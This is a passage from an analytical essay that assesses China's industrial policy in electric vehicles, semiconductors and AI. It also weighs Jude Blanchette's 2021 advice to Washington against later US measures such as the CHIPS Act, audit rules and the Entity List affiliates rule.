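Scott Kennedy, who edited the 2021 volume on state capitalism with Blanchette, reached a similarly mixed conclusion after eight years of research. In *The Power of Innovation*, Kennedy (2026) sorts industries by whether China has succeeded and whether its efforts have disrupted the world market. Electric vehicles are a disruptive success. Pharmaceuticals are a success that fits into the existing global industry, and commercial aircraft are a failure that has caused little disruption. He classes advanced semiconductors as a disruptive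 failure, because Chinese policy may be distorting the global market without achieving much.

Kennedy's and Rhodium's verdicts on pharmaceuticals can both be right, though they seem to clash, because a country can develop promising new drugs and still buy many of its existing ones from foreign firms. Kennedy expects the uneven pattern to last. One of his examples of failure is ballpoint pen tips. In 2015, Premier Li Keqiang complained that China had to import them, and the government gave producers more than $20 million to develop good ones. A state-owned steelmaker announced a breakthrough two years later, but imports were still growing as of 2023.

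According to Boullenois and her colleagues, Chinese firms advanced most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market or were too new to have an established world leader. Blanchette later made a similar point about new industries. On a podcast in February 2026, Trivium China's *Jude Blanchette on How China Views "The Rupture" in Global Politics* (2026), he told Polk that Xi had recognized early how much emerging technologies could offer China, because the West did not already dominate them. His claim is more specific than the 2021 forecast, and the contrast between electric cars and pen tips supports it.

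Blanchette was right about the waste too. Boullenois and colleagues describe "profound waste" as local governments rushed into duplicate projects. They also report that growth in total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its labor and capital, stagnated over the decade. Industrial policy can't be blamed for all of that stagnation, since the pandemic fell in the same period.

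The waste and the breakthroughs were connected, though Blanchette's forecast might suggest otherwise. By Wang's count, 500 electric vehicle ventures emerged in China between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 closed after the government began to withdraw subsidies in 2020. The survivors came out of the price war with very low costs. In 2025 BYD passed Tesla as the world's largest seller of battery-electric cars, with sales about 38 percent higher. If Blanchette's European executive had been in the car business, he would have been right about most of his Chinese competitors, but one of the survivors could still have put him out of business.

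### Can Beijing keep up the pace?

Beijing has responded to this record by expanding its industrial policy. Rhodium Group calls the new approach an "industrial policy of everything," which covers materials, components and machinery as well as finished goods. A revised technology roadmap in 2023 even included textiles and household appliances. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields where China still lags.

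The language does sound like a sprint. But Rhodium also finds that companies rarely leave the support system once they enter it. The train maker CRRC, a world leader for years, is still the seventh-largest recipient of direct subsidies among listed Chinese companies. Blanchette was right about the urgency, but a sprint has an end, and Beijing seems to have no plan to stop supporting the winners.

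A shortage of money may force Beijing to make choices. DiPippo and colleagues find that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have leveled off or declined since peaking around 2022, as local budgets tightened. Beijing has turned to mandates, such as telling banks where to lend and public bodies what to buy. Mandates shift the cost from the public budget to firms and banks, where it is much harder to measure. The government is also bringing guidance funds under closer central control, which could reduce duplication but might suppress the local experiments behind earlier successes.

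Selling the surplus abroad is also getting harder. DiPippo and his colleagues estimate China's manufacturing trade surplus at roughly 10 percent of GDP. That share is comparable to Germany's or South Korea's, but because China's economy is much larger, its surplus is the largest any country has ever run. Other governments are likely to respond with tariffs and subsidies of their own. Falling profits and weak private investment at home are further signs of strain. The program has so far continued despite these problems, and 2035, the year Blanchette chose for judging Xi's model, is still nine years away.

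### Chips

Self-reliance is hardest to achieve in semiconductors, because the United States and its allies control much of the chipmaking equipment and have restricted its sale. By 2025, China had reduced its dependence on imported memory chips but was still well behind in the most advanced processors. Kennedy's verdict of failure dates from March 2026.

Three months later, the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) described a more threatening situation. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. Export controls have kept the most advanced ones out of China, but Chinese firms have several hundred older machines that use deep ultraviolet light and are starting to make near-frontier chips with them. The institute expected that in 2026 these machines could print millions of high-end processor dies, which Huawei would package into AI chips.

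AEI was campaigning for tighter controls, and its figure is a forecast of capacity, not a count of working chips. Even if the forecast proves right, it would not fully contradict Kennedy. AEI proposes restricting China's ability to buy and upgrade the older machines, which would achieve little if China could already make good ones itself. Near-frontier chips made with foreign equipment would ease the shortage but leave much of China's dependence in place.

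Beijing is also making sure that Chinese chips have buyers. *China Trends 24*, from the French policy institute Institut Montaigne, reports that state-funded projects such as cloud computing and digital government must now use domestic products. Shanghai tried the policy first, with a 50 percent requirement. This guarantees sales for Huawei and smaller designers such as Cambricon and Biren, though guaranteed customers may be less demanding.

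### The gap in AI

Researchers at Blanchette's center examined AI in *Full Stack* in June 2025, again without him as an author. Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe state support at every level of the industry, from chips and computing power to research, talent and applications. They credit most of the industry's growth to private technology firms and think the state has made an already strong sector more competitive. They also find waste, including the inefficient allocation of scarce AI chips. They predict that China will remain "at least a close second" to the United States.

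Kyle Chan, the lead author, has since moved to the Brookings Institution. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are trying to put AI to use rather than aiming for artificial general intelligence. This fits Blanchette's account of Xi as a leader who expects technology to solve domestic problems.

AI has had a boom like the one in electric vehicles. China's rush to build large language models after ChatGPT appeared had produced at least 130 by mid-2023, about 40 percent of the world total. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the rush a significant waste of resources. Wang reports that many new data centers stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that about 80,000 AI companies dissolved or deregistered within two years. Competition also cut the price of using a model by more than 90 percent. Usage on China's public clouds in the first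 half of 2025 was nearly five times the total for all of 2024.

Computing power remains the main constraint on Chinese AI. In May 2025, Tencent cloud executive Wang Qi called limited computing resources "the most severe problem," according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. CSIS considers computing power almost certainly the largest single American advantage.

Chan and colleagues nonetheless found in 2025 that Chinese models were closing the performance gap with the best American ones, and customers abroad have since adopted them. Leia Wang reports that in February 2026 Chinese models processed more text than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A month later, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, overtook American ones on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with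 about 41 percent of downloads. Both comparisons measure popularity, which is partly due to low prices, so they are weak evidence of how close the best Chinese models are to the best American ones in ability.

Analysts disagree about how much of this progress is China's own. Chan and his colleagues attribute most of it to innovation at private Chinese firms. Some American critics argue that China could not have a competitive AI industry without imported chipmaking equipment, access to restricted American chips through cloud services in other countries, and capabilities taken from American models. One way to take these capabilities is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

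If the critics are right, China's best models are a weaker example of self-reliance than their popularity suggests, because their progress depends on continued access to American technology. They would also be a good example of what Blanchette and Polk in 2020 called hedged integration, in which Chinese companies learn from foreign technology while they still have access to it and the state pays for a domestic replacement.

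## Advice to the United States and its allies in 2021 and what followed

In a CSIS commentary in January 2021, Blanchette advised the incoming Biden administration to start by accepting that it had little power to change Xi's economic course. The Trump administration had put heavy economic pressure on Beijing, and Beijing had become more statist. Blanchette saw a good argument that cutting China out of supply chains had backfired by persuading Xi that state capitalism was the only viable path. He thought waiting for China's system to fail was no better, because it had defied predictions of failure for four decades.

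Washington could still control the terms on which Chinese firms entered the American market. Blanchette wrote that these firms have no inherent right of access to market economies if they won't operate openly and follow the rules. He wanted to keep and refine the Trump-era efforts to make Chinese investors disclose their owners and political connections, and to hold Chinese companies on American stock exchanges to the same audit standards as other listed companies. He also asked agencies to list their existing legal powers, which he considered strong but thought officials often failed to use.

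Blanchette next proposed research into Chinese firms' bond prospectuses, annual reports and procurement notices, which can show how a firm raises money, what state support it gets and how it uses joint ventures to obtain technology. He wanted money for tools to collect this material and, just as important, for experts who could interpret it. His priority was mapping ownership, since layers of subsidiaries help firms hide state ties and get around investment law and sanctions. He calculated that the 100 largest Chinese conglomerates alone contained 1.5 million companies. The government would then share what it learned with American and allied businesses. He believed most of them had no wish to help the Chinese military but could not trace such networks themselves.

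He called the domestic proposals "the hard part" and argued that no strategy would work for long without heavy investment in American infrastructure, education, health care and government. He also wanted a "market-friendly industrial policy." His objection to China's version was to its secrecy and mercantilist aims, and he pointed out that American military procurement and research budgets had helped produce the internet and GPS.

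Blanchette favored small international partnerships over a grand alliance. He proposed a "Five Eyes Plus," which would add the European Union and Japan to the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members would pool information on the ownership, financing and transactions of firms suspected of serving the Party's or the military's goals. He also called for new trade rules and institutions, but did not say what they should contain.

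### Ten years and the "Five I's"

Three months later, Blanchette told the congressional commission that calling for a "long-term strategy on China" was a verbal shortcut to sounding smart in Washington. He argued that over a long enough period, almost anything can count as a priority and leaders can leave the difficult parts to their successors. He thought Beijing was in a ten-year sprint, so he wanted an American plan for the next ten years, or two presidential terms. He expected the competition to be largely decided by then, even if it continued much longer.

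He proposed "Five I's" for the domestic part of the plan: infrastructure, immigration, institutions, industrial policy and investment. He called openness to people from around the world America's greatest strategic asset, and said security concerns about it must be weighed against its overwhelming benefits. "Institutions" meant new international bodies and rules, which he said the United States should help build without making its own primacy the goal. Industrial policy would mean targeted spending on neglected industries. He said this did not require Washington to set prices for goods such as pig iron, and that American capitalism had survived earlier government projects such as ARPANET, the network that preceded the internet.

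The last item, investment, meant a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests public money. Blanchette noted that Norway, Singapore and several American states have one, including Alaska, which pays residents directly. A federal fund could support citizens and companies in bad times and invest in technologies that private investors neglect. These two purposes conflict, because a reserve for recessions has to be easy to sell and a stake in an unproven technology usually isn't. Blanchette did not say where the money would come from. Norway and Alaska had oil revenue to save, while the federal government borrows to cover its ordinary spending.

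The ten-year limit was the more original idea. It was meant to force priorities, but the Five I's set few. Each covers a huge field, and Blanchette did not rank them or give them budgets or targets.

### Alternatives in the October 2021 volume

Daniel Ikenson, a trade policy analyst, criticized the case for transparency in his chapter for Kennedy and Blanchette. He argued that everyone already knows China's global companies mix commercial and political aims, so demanding more disclosure would achieve little and might legitimize the system. In his view, Beijing had no reason to change while foreigners bore so much of the burden. He wanted to shift more of it to China through export controls, investment restrictions and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology.

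Ikenson acknowledged that such restrictions could cost American firms sales and speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. But he thought Beijing had probably committed itself to that drive long before, in which case American policy should not be blamed for it. This is a serious answer to Blanchette's worry about backfiring, but it addresses the direction of Chinese policy better than its speed, since a government can want its own chip industry for decades and find the money only when a supplier cuts it off. Ikenson's restrictions also depend on the information he dismissed, because a ban on selling to a company does little good if exporters can't tell which other companies it owns.

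How hard the United States and its allies should push China depends on how much harm its system does. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argued that it slows innovation everywhere. When subsidized firms take sales from more inventive foreign rivals, those rivals have less to spend on research. ITIF estimated that if Ericsson and Nokia had made all of Huawei's and ZTE's sales, the world would have had 20 percent more research on telecommunications equipment and 75 percent more essential 5G patents. The estimate assumes that Ericsson and Nokia would have spent on research at the same rate without two big competitors. Atkinson's other main example was solar power. China's share of the world market rose from 14 percent in 2006 to almost 60 percent in 2011, and solar patenting peaked that year as foreign producers shrank or closed.

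Kroeber drew the opposite lesson from solar panels. He argued that the damage to a small industry was trivial beside the benefit of cheap clean energy, and that governments could pay for any missing research themselves. He wanted the United States to separate three kinds of complaint. If the complaint is that China is large and successful, the United States should become more competitive at home. If it is that Chinese policy distorts markets, the United States should show the harm and organize joint pressure, for example by joining the Pacific trade pact (CPTPP). If it is a real security threat, the United States should respond firmly, but Kroeber considered such threats few and thought that exaggerating them would damage US credibility with allies.

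Kroeber's insistence on evidence of harm is useful, but one of his examples is now out of date. He wrote that two decades of support had produced no globally competitive Chinese rival to American carmakers, and BYD has since passed Tesla in electric car sales. His claims about aircraft and advanced chips were better supported.

Blanchette left his "new rules" undefined. The most detailed counterpart was in the chapter by Daniel Crosby, a trade lawyer in Geneva. WTO members normally give one another equally favorable treatment, on the assumption that markets decide who sells what. Crosby reasoned that if the Chinese state decides instead, its trading partners should also have a say. He proposed that members first assess whether China's system is compatible with WTO rules. If it isn't, they could make equal treatment conditional and negotiate import quantities in the affected sectors, as trade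 officials once did with planned economies. Industries where market principles still prevail would be exempt.

Claire Reade, a former American trade official, doubted that this could happen, because changing the rules requires a consensus of WTO members. Her advice was the closest to Blanchette's. She wrote that no country had ever faced a competitor like this, so nobody knew which responses would do more harm than good. She therefore advised Washington to act quickly on measures with clear benefits, such as research, worker training and infrastructure, and cautiously on the rest, adjusting as evidence came in. She expected more from allies passing similar laws in parallel than from a new organization.

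In the closing chapter, Kennedy warned against doing "all of the above," since some of the options work against each other. The warning also applies to Blanchette's program, because closer screening of foreign investors and researchers can easily discourage the immigrants he wanted to attract. He offered no rule for choosing between the two aims beyond saying that the benefits of openness were overwhelming.

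### Tracing ownership in practice

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that uses public records to investigate security threats, was already attempting the kind of mapping Blanchette recommended. Its program director, Jason Arterburn, testified to the same commission in March 2021. In *The Party-State in China's Military-Industrial Complex*, Arterburn (2021) used Chinese corporate registrations to chart every company within five links of SASAC, as either a subsidiary or a recipient of investment.

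In one of his examples of such tracing, Tsinghua University's holding company controlled TusPark, a builder of technology parks that had investments in 65 companies. One of them, Beijing Highlander, had tried to obtain U.S. Navy submarine rescue technology for the Chinese navy through front companies, according to American indictment filings from 2019. But Arterburn cautioned that a university's stake in a company does not prove wrongdoing. Large groups also do many unrelated things. China Poly Group, for example, had one subsidiary on the Entity List for weapons proliferation and another that ran one of the world's biggest art auction houses.

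He concluded that ownership alone could not show whether Beijing would use a company, and added four other signs: the political posts its owners and managers hold, how sensitive its industry is, how easily regulators can supervise its market, and how well its commercial goals match the state's. Arterburn's *Party Capital* (2021) applied this framework to public disclosures from more than 70,000 Chinese companies, universities and civil society groups. The method starts with basic data on each organization, adds the risk signs, and picks out networks for people to investigate.

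Blanchette gave Arterburn advice on *Party Capital*, and Arterburn quotes the "CCP Inc." essay approvingly, so the paper applies Blanchette's argument more than it independently tests it. *Party Capital* also exposed practical problems that the January commentary did not address. American securities filings rarely give the Chinese names of people and companies, so matching them with Chinese records is slow. Information about Party committees is seldom public. Arterburn also warned that overstating the Party's control would distract Washington from simpler fixes, such as making companies based in the United States disclose their real owners.

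Later mapping projects were often narrower. OpenSanctions' *C4ADS Long Shadows (Xinjiang)* covers companies linked to one regional body, the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps. OpenSanctions' *C4ADS Fractured Veins (Xinjiang Mining Industry)* connects mines in Xinjiang to their ultimate owners. Academic research has been broader, and the dataset behind *China's Global Ownership* (2026) traces Chinese shareholders through tax havens such as the Cayman Islands, where they no longer show up in official investment statistics.

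Concealment remained a problem in the United States. ITIF's *How Some Chinese Companies Obscure Ties to China* (2025) describes three firms, in aerospace, construction machinery and batteries, that presented themselves as American while Beijing kept ultimate control. In March 2025 the Treasury Department had exempted companies formed in the United States from a new duty to report their real owners, nearly the opposite of what Arterburn had advised.

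### What governments did

Washington took up most of these subjects after 2021, but that is no evidence of Blanchette's influence. Many people were recommending similar measures, and the main law on audits passed a month before his commentary appeared.

That law, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020, would remove companies from American exchanges if their auditors blocked U.S. inspectors for three years in a row. Beijing had long refused access on grounds of state secrecy, but it signed an agreement in August 2022, and that December the American audit regulator announced that it had complete access for the first time. Congress then shortened the deadline to two years. Beijing yielded to a narrow demand backed by a believable penalty, a much smaller concession than giving up its economic model.

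An audit checks a company's accounts, however, and reveals little about the Party's role in the company. Michael Callahan and Curtis Milhaupt, in their chapter for Kennedy and Blanchette, thought the first disclosure rules under the act were based on a misunderstanding of how Party influence works. Among listed SOEs that had amended their charters as the Party instructed, 74 percent now required the board to consult the Party committee before major decisions, as did 37 percent of the listed private firms that had made such amendments. In November 2021 the USCC recommended that American public companies with facilities in China also report each year on any Party committee in their operations there.

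Biden signed a large infrastructure law in November 2021 and the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. The CHIPS Act provided about $52 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion to encourage manufacturing in the United States, and barred recipients from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. It was roughly the kind of industrial policy Blanchette had described, with published conditions and a focus on a single strategic industry.

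The Trump administration went further in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, paying for much of it with CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received. A month earlier, the Defense Department had announced an investment in the rare-earth producer MP Materials. Trump had ordered officials in February 2025 to draw up a plan for a sovereign wealth fund, but the government bought these stakes one by one, without first setting up a fund with common rules. The purchases resemble those of China's investor state more than those of Norway's savings fund, though the government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with its directors on most matters.

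Immigration policy moved away from Blanchette's advice. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment, initially for twelve months, on new applications for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The plan was for two terms, but Biden served only one, and Trump kept some of his industrial policy while changing its methods.

In Europe, Beijing did more than Washington to stop the investment agreement that had worried Blanchette. The EU and China concluded it in principle in December 2020. In March 2021 the EU sanctioned Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing responded by sanctioning members of the European Parliament and others. The Parliament froze ratification that May. The United States and the EU also set up a Trade and Technology Council in 2021, with working groups on export controls and investment screening, but it coordinated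 policy and was not the intelligence-sharing coalition Blanchette had in mind.

Ownership mapping came closest to having legal force in a rule on subsidiaries. Until 2025, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American technology through a subsidiary that was not on it. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the Commerce Department extended the restrictions on September 29, 2025 to foreign companies owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by listed organizations. Stakes are added together, so the rule applies if one listed company owns 30 percent of a firm and another owns 25 percent. An exporter therefore has to know every owner. The rule would not cover a firm whose only listed owner held 49 percent, even if that stake brought effective control.

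The rule was in force for only six weeks before Washington suspended it for a year from November 10. In exchange, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the pause until January 10, 2027. Kharon, a company that sells trade-risk data, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signaled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China.

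In his 2021 advice, Blanchette treated access to Western markets as something Washington could grant on conditions. The rare-earth exchange showed that Beijing could set conditions too. Despite this bargaining, the Commerce Department added controls on advanced chips and on remote access to computing power in some foreign data centers on November 16, 2026, a week after the extension took effect, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

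### The 2025 essay with Ryan Hass

Blanchette returned to American strategy in the January/February 2025 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, writing with Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, a former China director at the National Security Council. *Know Your Rival, Know Yourself* (2025) argues that Americans habitually overrate their rivals. This sometimes helps, as when Soviet successes in space led Washington to create NASA and spend more on science. It can also lead to disasters such as the Vietnam War. Blanchette and Hass consider an overestimate useful when it produces constructive action without paranoia or commitments the country can't sustain.

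They describe a China with a collapsing property market, indebted local governments and a leader who has silenced the advisers who might correct him. The United States has deeper capital markets, more skilled immigrants and a network of allies that China cannot match. In their Foreign Affairs essay, they add that Beijing's greatest successes have tended to come where the United States made little effort, as in 5G. They recommend more money for research and advanced industries, targeted immigration reform, stronger alliances and a rebuilt defense industry.

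Part of the comparison was soon out of date. Blanchette and Hass cited 61 significant American models in 2023 against 15 Chinese ones as evidence of a substantial American lead in AI, but by mid-2025 researchers at Blanchette's own center found that Chinese models were closing the performance gap. Foreign Affairs' *Why America Shouldn't Underestimate Chinese Power* (2025) summarizes the view of Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, both former Biden administration officials, that a new consensus about China's weakness was dangerously wrong. Scobell and He (2026) fault alarmists, skeptics and advocates of "right-sizing" for measuring China's capabilities but neglecting its intentions.

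Blanchette's domestic advice had changed little since 2021. It still covered research, industry, immigration and alliances, and now included defense production. But the essay's recommendations leave out audits, ownership mapping, the sovereign wealth fund and new trade rules. His main concern in 2021 was that Washington would count on China's failure. In 2025 he was more afraid that panic would lead Americans to close their doors and waste their advantages. He also dropped the ten-year deadline, and he and Hass expected the competition to define "the coming decades."
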